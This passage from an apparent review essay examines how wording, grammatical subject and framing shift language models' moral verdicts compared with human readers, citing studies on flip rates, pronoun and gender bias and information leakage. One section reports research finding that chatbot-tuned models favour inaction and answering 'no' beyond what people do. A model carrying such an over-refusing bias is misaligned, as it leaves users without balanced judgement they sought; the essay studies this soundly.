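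These rewrites changed the narrator but kept each person's role as subject or object. In one post, "he gave me his old gaming chair" became "their partner gave the main person an old gaming chair". The giver is the subject and the agent of both sentences, so the 24.3 per cent is not an estimate of the effect of switching from active to passive.

It may not isolate the effect of point of view either. Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites of all kinds and agreed that all preserved the central conflict, but the rewritten sentence about the chair omits the man's gender and the fact that the chair had been his. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such rewrites can alter who seems to be acting and with what intent. They also describe adapting the evaluation prompt to each format, and changing the prompt can flip verdicts by itself.

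### Fragile verdicts and the form of the question

Verdicts flipped most often in disputes without a clear culprit. The flip rate was 54.0 per cent for verdicts that blamed no one and 50.6 per cent for those that blamed everyone, compared with 29.8 per cent for verdicts against the narrator and 8.9 per cent for verdicts against the other party. The ranking is more reliable than the figures, which do not match the paper's overall flip rate of 12.4 per cent. Even with more than half of the original verdicts blaming the other party, the four rates imply an overall rate of at least 18 per cent.

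A model was also more likely to flip its judgement on disputes where it was already inconsistent. The changes were often serious, with 58 per cent of all flips moving the narrator from blamed to cleared or the reverse.

The form of the question also had a large effect. In a test on 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped more than a fifth of the verdicts. So did moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the task. Removing the instructions, so that the model just replied to the post, flipped 55 per cent. In a larger sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, removing them reduced the share of verdicts against the narrator from 38.2 per cent to 9.2 per cent.

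These figures may be larger than they would be in ordinary use, for two reasons. The sample had equal numbers of posts for each of the four main verdicts, which overrepresented the fragile ones. And when there were no instructions, another model sorted the free-text replies into verdicts, a task on which two human annotators agreed only 66.1 per cent of the time. The annotators agreed 88.7 per cent of the time on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all. The finding that models blame narrators less when nobody asks for a verdict is therefore fairly secure, but the claim that the form of the question matters more than how the story is told is less secure.

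Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were not much steadier. Four of them had an overall flip rate of 19.4 per cent on the larger sample. The three whose reasoning is visible re-examined their conclusions in 45.8 per cent of cases. When a model did this under all three ways of asking the question, its verdicts agreed 37.9 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent when it never did. Re-examination probably indicated a hard case rather than caused the instability, since different models tended to re-examine their conclusions on the same disputes.

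In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik found that reasoning models were insensitive to whether a risky choice was described in terms of gains or losses. But those choices had expected payoffs that a model could calculate, unlike a quarrel over a gaming chair.

### "Should" and "should not"

Another way to test invariance is to keep the story fixed and reword the proposal that the model judges. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, whose revised version appeared in April 2026, did this with 14 dilemmas and 23 models. In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford an operation that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just worked at a business that would be easy to rob. The model agrees or disagrees with one of four proposals. The last three columns show how often models endorsed the action, in per cent, averaged over all 14 dilemmas:

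| Proposal | Answer that endorses robbery | Small open-source | US commercial | Chinese commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They should rob the store. | Agree | 29 | 25 | 31 |
| They should not rob the store. | Disagree | 80 | 40 | 27 |
| They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store. | Agree | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store. | Disagree | 97 | 61 | 49 |

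Converting every answer into an endorsement or rejection of the action makes the four wordings comparable. In a companion audit, Elkins and Chun (2026), in *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*, explain the logic: if 60 per cent of answers agree that someone should do a thing, 40 per cent ought to agree that they should not. Their Syntactic Variation Index is the highest endorsement rate among the four wordings minus the lowest:

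SVI = max P(f) − min P(f),

where P(f) is the endorsement rate under wording f, estimated from 30 answers. A score of 0 means that the wording made no difference, and 1 means that it completely reversed the decision. The mean was 0.52. Small open-source models averaged 0.81, and both commercial groups averaged 0.36. Scores for individual models ran from 0.00 for Gemini 3 Flash to 1.00 for OLMo 3 7B. Reasoning helped in some cases: Grok 4.1 scored 0.48 without it and 0.23 with it.

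Some of this spread is due to chance. A model with an even chance of endorsing the action under every wording would score about 0.19 on average, because four rates estimated from 30 answers each will rarely match exactly. But chance alone can't explain a mean of 0.52, and Elkins and Chun found statistically significant differences in 61.9 per cent of the combinations of model and dilemma.

A more serious objection is that the wordings are not strictly equivalent. Someone who thinks robbery would be permissible but not required can consistently reject both "they should rob the store" and "they should not rob the store". Elkins and Chun chose dilemmas without obvious answers, where that position is easier to hold.

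Elkins and Chun suggest that the weaker models react to "rob the store" and miss the "not". The figures would fit equally well if these models tended to disagree with whatever they read. The open-source models disagreed with all four kinds of proposal more often than not. A model that disagreed every time would score exactly 1, because its answers would count as rejecting the action under the positive wordings and endorsing it under the negative ones. Either habit is a fault, but neither involves judging Lisa differently because of how a sentence presents her. They leave the passive voice to later work.

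*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), another of their papers, reports a much more favourable result. Emotional framing had almost no effect when models applied rules to high-stakes decisions. The effect size was 0.003, compared with 0.3 to 0.8 for people. Starting from an even split, effects of these sizes would shift decisions by about 0.15 percentage points for models and 15 to 36 points for people. Models may have resisted the framing because they had a clear rule to apply, which they lack when judging a quarrel between friends.

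### Who the sentence is about

Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, made smaller edits. They started with 550 sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard". Human annotators had labelled half of them reasonable and half unreasonable. The researchers wrote 27 versions of each sentence, changing the person ("you deserve", "she deserves"), the number and the gender, and asked nine models whether each of the 14,850 sentences was fair or unfair.

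Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, the most accurate of the nine models, classified second-person sentences as fair 7.0 percentage points less often than first-person ones, and third-person sentences 5.3 points more often. Every other model also classified third-person sentences as fair more often than second-person ones, by as much as 36.3 points in the smallest Llama model. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate "you" with commands and confrontations, but they did not test this.

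Gender also had large effects. The eight other models all called sentences about women fair more often than sentences about men, by 2.4 to 14.0 points. Seven of the eight also called sentences about non-binary people fair more often than sentences about men, by 9.8 to 29.5 points. Some of the sentences about non-binary people are awkward, such as "They, a non-binary person, deserve a raise", so the unusual phrasing may contribute.

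These edits are closer to a change in grammar than the retold Reddit posts are, but the person who deserves the raise is the subject of the sentence in every version. The results show that a model's judgement can depend on who that person is, but not what happens when the same two people swap places in a sentence.

### Telling the same facts differently

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed the tone and emphasis of a text. Their benchmark, FRAGILE, has 24,070 scenarios about moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicting personal obligations, each with two options. Some versions retell the scenario to bring out a particular value, such as safety or free expression. Others stress that an option's consequences will come soon or late, or describe the option more vividly.

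The average flip rate was 28.6 per cent, and the conference abstract, *FRAGILE*, adds that the flips consistently followed the direction of the framing. But Hwang and colleagues also measured how often plain paraphrases changed the decision. These are the ranges across the three small open models in their main experiment, in per cent:

| What the rewrite stresses | Flips after framing | Flips after plain paraphrase |
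|---|---|---|
| A particular value | 36.3 to 47.2 | 18.0 to 21.5 |
| Early or late consequences | 23.0 to 37.9 | 15.9 to 23.3 |
| Vivid detail | 8.6 to 17.4 | 11.3 to 18.5 |

Vivid detail had no more effect than ordinary paraphrasing. Stressing a value had a clear effect of its own, although the framing always favoured the option the model had not originally chosen. The rates therefore measure how often someone could deliberately change a model's decision, which is more often than the decision would change by accident.

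Hwang and colleagues fault van Nuenen and Sachdeva, among others, for letting hidden differences of fact into their rewrites. FRAGILE has the same weakness in places. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which no longer mentions harm. The versions about time change whether an option helps "right now" or "months from now", which is surely a difference of fact, and an important one in medical triage. The language model that checked the rewrites had instructions to treat such changes as framing. Framing by time flipped up to 78.8 per cent of the triage decisions, but a doctor might reasonably have changed some of them too.

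Telling the models to be objective raised flip rates to between 50.7 and 53.1 per cent, roughly what choosing at random between two options would produce. Hwang and colleagues reduced the rates to between 13.2 and 21.1 per cent by adjusting the models' internal activations and prompting them to rely on core values.

### Consistent but wrong

A model that answered "the perpetrator, 100 per cent" to every story would be perfectly invariant. It would be right about Dan and Lisa, but it would give the same answer about two people who had provoked each other. In the artillery exercise, if it took the soldier who carried out the order for the perpetrator, it would clear the platoon leader who knowingly chose the building with people inside. A model that chose its verdict by tossing a fair coin would also satisfy the formal statement, since its verdicts would have the same probabilities whatever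 the text.

Real models can be consistent for similarly poor reasons. A model that called all of Fernandes and colleagues' sentences fair would never change its answer because of a pronoun, and would be right exactly half the time. GPT-4o mini and the largest Llama model lean towards calling sentences fair. They rarely misjudged any version of a fair sentence but often called unfair ones fair, and were right about 69 per cent of the time overall. Elkins and Chun point out that a model could consistently give harmful advice and still count as robust on their index.

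De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues showed that training can improve consistency without improving judgement. They trained Gemma-4 4B by having it write arguments about dilemmas from classic novels and rewarding the ones it rated best. After training, reversing the order of the options flipped 6.6 per cent of its verdicts on ambiguous moral scenarios, down from 14.3 per cent. It still sided with the narrator whichever side told the story about as often as before (44.0 per cent), and it accepted the user's framing of a problem more often (7.5 per cent, up from 5.2). Its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent.

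Showing the untrained model four worked examples cut the flips further, to 2.1 per cent. With these examples, it accepted the user's framing in 29.0 per cent of cases and classified 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios as impossible to resolve, up from 5.

A defender of invariance can accept all this, because they claim only that invariance is necessary for good judgement, not that it is sufficient. If a case has a right answer and two accounts of the same facts get opposite verdicts, one of the verdicts must be wrong. A researcher can know this without knowing which one is wrong, which is useful in a field where people disagree about the answers.

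Adding pairs of texts that differ in a fact can expose a model that always blames the perpetrator. If "Dan forced Lisa into the car" becomes "Dan invited Lisa into the car", the judgement of Dan should change, and a model that gives the same answer to both has failed. But to write such pairs, researchers must decide which facts should change the judgement and in which direction. Those are moral judgements that researchers can avoid if they test only for invariance.

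## The view that a model should respond as people do

Suppose a charity is writing a leaflet about sexual assault and worries that readers will blame the victim. It has two drafts, one mostly about the victim, Lisa, and one mostly about the perpetrator, Dan, and asks a language model how readers of each will judge her. If the model bases its prediction on its own judgement, and that judgement never changes with the wording, it will predict the same reaction to both. If Niemi and Young's result holds for these readers, that prediction will be wrong, and the charity might print the draft that leads readers to blame Lisa more.

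Other uses need the same kind of prediction. A psychologist can describe a person to a model, show it a story and have it fill in the questionnaire that a human participant would get. A lawyer can try out an opening statement on simulated jurors. In each case the right answer is whatever people would say, even if they would be embarrassed by it. If jurors blame a woman slightly more because she is the subject of most of the sentences, a simulated jury that doesn't is inaccurate, even if its judgement is fair.

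Young and Phillips's pilot suggests that many people might disown such a difference if they saw both wordings. But most readers see only one, so they cannot notice the inconsistency. A simulation has to reproduce their reaction to the version they read.

### Predicting a judgement and making one

Predicting how much readers will blame Lisa is different from judging how much she is to blame. A barrister may know that jurors will hold a woman's drinking against her and still not hold it against her. A model could likewise take account of the wording when it predicts readers' judgements and ignore it when it gives its own. Someone can therefore accept the human standard for predictions and invariance for the model's own judgements.

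Matching people is harder to defend when the user wants advice. If Lisa asks a chatbot whether she was at fault, she wants a judgement of what she did, not a prediction of how strangers would react to her wording. Blame is a human practice, so people's judgements are arguably the best evidence of how it works. But that supports learning from the judgements people would stand by after comparing the cases, rather than copying a difference that many of them drop as soon as they see both questions.

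Some biases may still be worth keeping. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that anyone who wants to remove cognitive biases from models must first decide which ones the models should have, and suggests judging each bias by how well it works in the world. If readers do tend to treat the subject of a sentence as the agent, the habit would serve them well most of the time, because the subject usually is the agent. But it would mislead them about "Lisa was forced by Dan", even though that sentence explicitly names Dan as the agent.

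### Comparing one factor at a time

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) counted how often models agreed with people, then tried a more informative comparison. They collected 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers and asked 25 people a yes-or-no question about each. In one story, a company lets Lauren use a weak computer in the mornings and Jane in the afternoons. Jane logs on in the morning while Lauren is using it, and the computer crashes. Of the people asked, 92 per cent said Jane caused the crash.

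Overall agreement was low. GPT-4, the best of the models at the time, matched the human answer (yes, no or ambiguous) on 43.1 per cent of the stories about cause and 41.9 per cent of those about whether a harmful act was permissible. People were divided on so many of the moral stories that a model that called them all ambiguous would have scored 46.8 per cent.

For the second comparison, two experts labelled each story with the factors that psychologists had varied, such as whether an event broke a rule or whether a harm was avoidable. Nie and colleagues then calculated how much each factor changed the answers. For avoidable harm, the calculation is

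Δ = average P(yes | harm inevitable) − average P(yes | harm avoidable),

where "yes" means that the act was permissible. They did this separately for people and for each model. The name for this quantity is the average marginal component effect, and a value of zero means that the factor made no difference.

The results showed differences that a single agreement score would hide. People were more inclined to call an event a cause if it broke a rule than if it was merely unusual. GPT-4 had the same tendency, but ChatGPT had the opposite one. People also found it more acceptable to cause harm as a side effect than as a means to an end, but no model clearly showed that preference.

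The same method suits grammatical subject, because the effect of the subject is likely to be small compared with the differences between stories. These invented figures show Lisa's share of the blame, in per cent:

| | Story about Dan | Story about Lisa | Effect of focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 13 | +3 |
| Model A | 20 | 23 | +3 |
| Model B | 12 | 11 | −1 |

Model B's ratings are closer to people's on both stories, so it would score higher on overall agreement. But a charity that relied on those ratings would print the wrong draft. Model A's ratings rank the drafts correctly, even though they assign Lisa far more blame than people do.

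The method can also separate the effect of being the grammatical subject from the effect of being the agent. With the four sentences about the trip to the studio, a researcher would average Lisa's blame over the two in which she is the subject and subtract her average blame over the two in which Dan is the subject. Grouping the same four answers by agent instead gives the effect of making her the agent. Niemi and Young's stories changed subject and agent together, so their data give only the combined effect in humans.

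MoCa's own estimates do not separate the factors this clearly. Its stories come from different papers, so those with inevitable harm may also differ from the rest in other ways. Pairs of stories that differ only in grammatical subject would largely avoid this problem.

The choice of stories may matter too. *A moral Turing test* reports that two GPT-3.5 models, like people, accepted a sacrifice more readily if it was impersonal, such as diverting a trolley, than if it required pushing someone to his death. Nie and colleagues tested the same two models, among others, and found that only ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared people's reluctance to use personal force.

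### Who should get the kidney

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, August 2026) shows that a model can agree with people on one question about responsibility and disagree on the next. The study gave 12 models stories about two patients who need the same kidney and are alike except that Patient B smoked, drank heavily, took drugs or ate badly. It tested seven of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and took its human ratings from earlier research on the same scenarios.

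The table shows average ratings, from 1 to 5, of Patient B's responsibility, and how much they changed when B gave up the habit after the diagnosis instead of continuing.

| B's responsibility for | People | Models with reasoning | Models without | Change if B quit, people | Change if B quit, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The habit | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| The illness | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 | −0.33 | −0.46 |
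| Not getting the kidney | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 | −0.79 | −0.89 |

The average rating of responsibility for the habit across all the models was 4.43, almost identical to people's. Models with reasoning also matched people on the other two questions, while models without it gave lower ratings. Quitting affected people's and models' ratings similarly, barely changing responsibility for the habit but greatly changing responsibility for missing the transplant.

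In a second set of stories, Hosseini and colleagues varied whether Patient B could have known about the risk. This hardly changed people's ratings, but models held B much less responsible if the information had been hard to get. Models were also far less inclined than people to call it B's own "fault" that B did not get the kidney. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models resist the word "fault" more than the word "responsible", and that people make no such distinction. However, the two words appeared in different questions, on different scales and after different stories, so the comparison isn't a minimal pair.

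People and models differed most on who should get the kidney. While 67.6 per cent of people gave it to Patient A, who had no bad habit, models chose at random in 82.6 per cent of their answers. Models also rated deciding on the basis of B's habit as more unfair than people did (5.61 out of 7, compared with 3.90). The models' visible reasoning usually described B as responsible but discounted this on grounds of fairness.

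Whether this counts as a failure depends on the task. A hospital that used these models to predict how the public would react to a kidney lottery would be badly misled. But if the hospital wanted advice, a lottery would be a respectable recommendation, and Hosseini and colleagues do not claim that people are right to reject it.

The study's first set of stories uses an agentless passive, "Patient A was selected to receive the kidney". The question that follows is whether Patient B is responsible for not being selected. The study did not vary grammar, but both people and models might have rated B less responsible if the sentence had named the doctor.

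Each model also usually gave much the same answer when asked again. Hosseini and colleagues ran each one ten times per story, with settings that allow its answers to vary. The typical model gave its most common rating in 63 to 84 per cent of runs, depending on the question. Hosseini and colleagues therefore compared averages across models with averages across people, rather than counting ten runs of a model as ten participants.

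This matters for anyone who wants to simulate a jury. If 30 per cent of potential jurors would put some blame on Lisa, a random jury of 12 would include at least one of them about 99 times in 100. A model that always gave the majority answer would produce 12 jurors who agreed, and a lawyer using the simulation would never hear the argument that might lead to a hung jury.

### A bias towards "no"

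Models can also respond to wording that barely affects people. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all now several generations old. The first study gave 22 dilemmas to the models and to 285 Americans. Two more studies, with 474 and 491 participants, reworded the dilemmas and added everyday conflicts from Reddit. Cheung and colleagues asked the models either to emulate people's decisions or to advise on them.

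The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. One dilemma involved a job that you hate but that helps a lot of people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option in such dilemmas about half the time, whether or not it required action. Models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it did not.

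Models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Cheung and colleagues asked about the Reddit conflicts in two ways, along the lines of "Am I in the wrong for doing this?" and "Am I in the wrong if I don't?" The change in wording shifted answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

The human figure helps answer the objection to Elkins and Chun's test, that the wordings may not be true opposites. If many participants had thought both courses acceptable here, they would have answered "no" to both questions and produced a large gap. The small gap suggests that ordinary readers treat the questions as near opposites, which makes the models' inconsistency harder to excuse. Even someone who wants models to be invariant can use human data to check whether two wordings mean the same thing to readers.

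In the last of the four studies, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of these biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1, as described in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). One had only its initial training on text, one was trained further as a chatbot, and the third, called Centaur, was trained further on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong biases towards inaction and towards "no". A company that wants to predict people's judgements may therefore do better with a model that it hasn't trained to be a pleasant assistant. But a model that lacks a bias doesn't necessarily judge as people do, since people often prefer inaction too.

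Models exaggerate other human biases too. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* found that models judged people's competence from their faces, as humans do, but the effect was larger in models. A model that blamed Lisa 15 points more when she was the subject would correctly predict the direction of the human effect but not its size.

### Same answer, different reason

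A model can reproduce people's answers while responding to something that people ignore. In a student workshop paper, *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, Chatterjee (2026) looked for this in the labelling of political news. Experts had marked 1,265 articles as left, centre or right. Chatterjee trained a small OpenAI model further on such labels, which raised its accuracy score from 50 to 72 out of 100. She then estimated how far each set of labels depended on whether an article was positive or negative about its topics.

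The retrained model's labels depended on sentiment for three of the nine topic groups, but sentiment had no statistically significant effect on the experts' labels for any group. Chatterjee concludes that the model had learned a shortcut. For two of the groups, social issues and the Trump presidency, the estimated effects for the model and the experts were in opposite directions.

The evidence is weaker for the third group, foreign affairs. The estimates were almost equal, at −0.013 for the model and −0.014 for the experts, but only the model's was significant. Chatterjee warns that the sample may have been too small to detect effects in the experts' labels. Another weakness is that a language model measured the sentiment and nobody checked its scores against human readers.

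The worry applies to Lisa even if this example is shaky. A model might blame her more in victim-focused stories because her name comes first in more sentences or appears more often. It would then match people's judgements on Niemi and Young's stories but go wrong on a story that constantly named her as the object. The labels on answer options can also affect judgements. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgements, and that earlier comparisons with people were unreliable.

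A defender of the human standard can reply that a model can predict accurately without thinking as people do. It must still respond to the same features of the text, or its accuracy will disappear when the texts change. Researchers can test for this by comparing factors one at a time, provided they set the factors themselves. Chatterjee had to estimate the effect of sentiment from articles that differed in many other ways, while an experimenter can change the subject of a sentence and leave the rest unchanged.

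### Which people, and how large an effect

People don't all respond alike, so anyone who wants a model to match "the human effect" has to specify which humans. Niemi and Young found that blame varied with moral values more than with wording. This doesn't by itself show that wording affects some people more than others, since a group that blames victims more might be no more sensitive to grammar. But in Bohner's experiment with news reports, only readers who accepted rape myths responded to the passive. If half of all readers shift by six points and the other half don't shift at all, a model that always shifts by three points matches the average but not any individual reader.

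Prompts can change which people a model resembles. Nie and colleagues gave one GPT-3.5 model 25 personas, and its agreement with people on the moral stories ranged from 18.5 to 37.1 per cent. An automatic search for better prompts found "James is a consequentialist", meaning someone who judges acts by their results, which raised agreement from 32.3 to 40.4 per cent. This doesn't show that the participants were consequentialists. A prompt chosen to improve overall agreement may give the model a moral outlook that few participants hold, with unknown effects on how it responds to wording.

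Anyone using a model to predict people's responses should name the population they want to predict. The charity cares about the people who will read its leaflet, and it can compare the model with a sample of them. When a model gives advice, naming a population doesn't explain why that population's biases should count. If readers in Lisa's town blame her more because of the passive, that gives a chatbot no reason to judge her more harshly.

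The size of the effect is also uncertain. A model that shifted the victim's share of the blame by half a point and one that shifted it by six points would both fit Niemi and Young's data. Estimating the average shift to within one point would take about 2,800 participants, roughly eight times as many as Niemi and Young had.

People who think a model should respond as people do can start with the larger and better replicated effect in English, which comes from leaving out what Mrs Smith did to the candle. If a model doesn't respond to that change, there is little reason to think it simulates readers. Even a model that does respond would still need to be tested on "Lisa was taken to the studio by Dan", and new human data would be needed for the same sentence.

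## The view that the choice of subject is evidence

Suppose a police officer writes in a report that Lisa was pushed down the stairs, but never mentions who pushed her. A careful reader will suspect that the officer didn't find out, because an officer who knew that Dan did it would probably have written "Dan pushed Lisa". The reader has learned something from the officer's choice of words as well as from what the words mean.

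The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie base a general argument on inferences of this kind in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006). Researchers usually say that a framing effect occurs when people respond differently to equivalent descriptions, and they often treat it as an error. Sher and McKenzie argue that this use of "equivalent" is too loose. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if neither can be true without the other, but they are information equivalent only if a reader can infer nothing relevant from the writer's choice between them. On their account, a framing effect is irrational only when the descriptions are information equivalent.

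"Dan forced Lisa" and "Lisa was forced by Dan" are logically equivalent. A rational reader could still judge them slightly differently if writers who choose one tend to know or think something different from writers who choose the other.

### How a choice of words leaks information

*Framing Effects and Rationality* (Sher and McKenzie, 2008) argues that a reader can learn different things from two logically equivalent sentences, because the reader also knows which sentence somebody wrote. For example, "Dan pushed Lisa" and "Lisa was pushed by Dan" are equivalent, but "the officer wrote 'Dan pushed Lisa'" is not equivalent to "the officer wrote 'Lisa was pushed by Dan'". This answers the objection that a reader should learn the same from both sentences because whatever follows from one follows from the other.

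The formal version is short. Let A and B be two wordings, and let C be a background fact that matters to the judgement. If writers choose A more often when C is true than when it is false, so that

P(A | C) > P(A | not C),

then by Bayes' theorem C is more probable after A than after B:

P(C | A) > P(C | B).

The strength of the cue depends on how far apart the two probabilities in the first line are. Suppose that officers leave out the agent in 90 per cent of their reports when they can't establish who pushed someone, and in 20 per cent when they can. A reader who started with even odds and then saw a report that left out the agent should think it 82 per cent likely that the officer didn't know who it was.

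Suppose an account of an assault names Dan throughout but makes Lisa the subject of most sentences. Suppose also that writers who think a victim was partly at fault write this way 60 per cent of the time, and other writers 50 per cent. A reader who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the writer faulted Lisa should raise that estimate to 12 per cent after reading this account, or lower it to 8 per cent after reading one that makes Dan the subject of most sentences. The reasoning is the same as for the police report, but this cue is too weak to change the estimate much.

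Sher and McKenzie found that people both leave and pick up such cues. In one experiment, participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white, and others had the reverse. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice so that the unexpected colour often came up. When each colour came up three times, 83 per cent of those with one black side reported how often the die came up black, compared with 36 per cent of those with five. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they expected.

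In another experiment, participants had a full glass and an empty one. The experimenter asked them to pour water from one to the other and then hand over either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Participants were more likely to hand over the glass that had started full when asked for a half-empty cup. Questionnaires afterwards showed that participants hadn't realized the experiment was about their interpretation of the phrase.

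A third experiment is closer to a moral judgement. Participants described a company's research team to a supervisor. The team's success rate was always the same, but some participants had read that its members were admired scientists attempting difficult projects, and others that the team was incompetent. The first group was much more likely to report the success rate than the failure rate, so their choice of words reflected their opinion of the team.

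All three experiments are about proportions, which people can describe in terms of either part. They do not test whether a writer's choice between active and passive implicitly conveys any information.

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, defend framing effects on separate grounds. Someone who values a hat at between $10 and $20, with no exact figure in mind, makes no error by paying $12 for it on one day and refusing to on another. Blame is probably no more precise. If anything from 10 to 13 per cent is a reasonable share for Lisa, a judge can give either figure. But this doesn't excuse a judge who always gives the higher figure to victims who are grammatical subjects, because the same group then gets more blame every time.

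McKenzie and colleagues also report that people often see nothing unreasonable in responding differently to two frames, and that hearing arguments on both sides barely changes their minds. This makes it less safe to infer from Young and Phillips's pilot that people would disown an effect of wording once someone pointed it out.

### When a reader should update

The inference from the police report is about what the officer knew, so it gives a reader no reason to think that whoever pushed Lisa was less to blame or that Lisa was more to blame. The inference no longer holds if an earlier sentence names Dan, since the officer may have left his name out to avoid repeating it. It is also weaker if the police force tells officers not to name suspects before a charge, because they would then write the same sentence whatever they knew.

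Leaving out the agent can even be a reason for suspicion. If an officer writes that Lisa "was pushed to the ground" during an arrest, the reader might wonder whether the officer is protecting a colleague. In another report, the same construction can suggest that the writer doesn't know who the agent was.

It is even less clear which way a reader should update when an account of an assault focuses on the victim. If Lisa wrote it, she is the subject of most sentences because she is describing what happened to her. A friend might make her the subject out of sympathy, as Bohner suggested. Dan's lawyer might do so to draw attention to what she could have done differently. A reader who knows who wrote the account may have grounds to update one way or the other, but otherwise has little reason to update at all. A model that blames victims more whenever they are the subject, whoever is writing, is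 therefore not reasoning well from the evidence.

Correctly guessing the writer's opinion may not give the reader a reason to agree with it. A writer who saw the assault might have a low opinion of Lisa based on something the account leaves out. But if the writer has only read the same file as the reader, the opinion adds little evidence.

Wording should also matter less as the reader learns more, because someone who already knew everything about Dan and Lisa could learn nothing about them from the choice of subject. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) roughly tests whether models behave this way, though it varied gains and losses instead of grammar. Each model chose between a gamble and a safe option, with the outcomes worded as lives saved or lives lost. Before choosing, it could open some of seven cards of further information, with a limit of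 0, 2, 3 or 4.

Access to the cards narrowed the gap between the two wordings in most models. But in the study's balanced comparison, the gap fell within 10 percentage points in only 2 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit, and two models still had gaps of 28 to 66 points. If the models had been using the wording only to guess at missing facts, the cards would probably have narrowed the gap more. However, the cards may not have covered whatever the wording hinted at.

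### The two stories line by line

Before asking what a choice of subject leaks, it is worth checking whether the human evidence comes from descriptions that state the same facts. Niemi and Young print one of their four pairs of stories in full. Each version has six sentences:

| Story focused on Lisa | Story focused on Dan | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lisa "is approached by Dan" | Dan "approaches" Lisa | The subject |
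| He says she could be a successful model | The same | Nothing |
| "Lisa accompanies him to his studio" | "Dan takes her to his studio" | The subject, the agent and who seems to be in charge |
| She says she "doesn't want to do that stuff" | The same | Nothing |
| She "is continually asked" and "starts to get scared" | He "continues to ask her, scaring her" | The subject, whether the sentence names the asker, and whether it states the cause of her fear |
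| "She ends up engaging in sexual relations with him" | "He ends up engaging in sexual relations with her" | The subject and who seems to take the active part |

Only the opening sentences come close to a minimal pair. In the third sentence, "accompanies" suggests that Lisa chose to go, and "takes" suggests that Dan decided for her. Neither is certain, since a person can accompany someone reluctantly or be taken willingly. But each participant saw only one version, so readers of the two versions could reasonably have pictured different journeys. The next question was how things could have turned out differently, and for readers of Lisa's version an obvious answer was that she could have refused to go.

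In the fifth sentence of the story about Dan, "scaring her" makes his persistence the explicit cause of Lisa's fear. Readers of the other version can easily infer this, but they also read that she became scared only "eventually", a word with no counterpart in the story about Dan. Participants rating how far Dan forced her therefore had better evidence of intimidation in the story about him.

The last sentences are logically equivalent, because she cannot have sex with him unless he has sex with her. In Dan's version, "ends up" may work in his favour, since it makes him sound as if he had drifted into the encounter.

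Part of the human effect may therefore be a response to content. This would explain why the wording affected judgements of force most, since "takes" and "scaring her" bear directly on force. Niemi and Young saw a related problem in their fourth story, which they left out of the analysis of force because it contained the word "forced". But this explanation doesn't easily account for why Dan's responsibility rating hardly changed, since learning that he scared Lisa gives readers a reason to raise it. The rating may already have been too near the top of the scale to rise much.

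When a model rates Dan's use of force higher after reading "scaring her", that is ordinary reading comprehension, because the sentence reports that Dan caused the fear. It doesn't depend on information leakage. Information leakage is what a reader can still infer from the choice of words when two sentences report the same thing, as the opening sentences do.

Rewriting a story around the perpetrator can still reduce blame of the victim. Niemi and Young assigned the versions at random, so the rewriting did change the answers. Their advice to writers also still applies, because a journalist who shifts the focus of an article will probably change some verbs along with the subjects. But the difference in Lisa's blame doesn't show that readers were irrational, because the two groups read accounts that differed in more than grammar. The other three pairs may be closer to minimal pairs than this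 one, or further from them.

### What writers' choices reveal

When sentences do report the same facts, the argument needs evidence that a writer's grammatical choices correlate with what the writer knows or thinks. Studies of Reddit disputes and court opinions come close to addressing this question.

Zhou and colleagues used 22,795 posts from "Am I the Asshole" in which the top-voted comment either condemned the author and cleared the other party or did the opposite. From the experiments by Niemi and Young and by Bohner, they expected that condemned authors would more often be the subjects of their own passive sentences, as in "I was removed from the bridal party". Following Gray and Wegner's work on typecasting, they also expected condemned authors to appear more often as agents and less often as patients. The table shows how often the author filled each role, as a percentage of everyone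 and everything that did:

| Role in the sentence | Author condemned | Author cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a passive | 37.4 | 45.8 |
| Agent | 50.2 | 48.2 |
| Patient | 23.2 | 23.8 |

The passive result contradicts the first prediction, because authors whom readers cleared were more often the subjects of their passives. The results for agents and patients fit the second prediction, but the differences are tiny. They are statistically significant largely because the posts contain about 800,000 agents and even more patients. Zhou and colleagues also predicted the verdicts no better by counting passives than by using the length of the post. Adding agents and patients raised the prediction score by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

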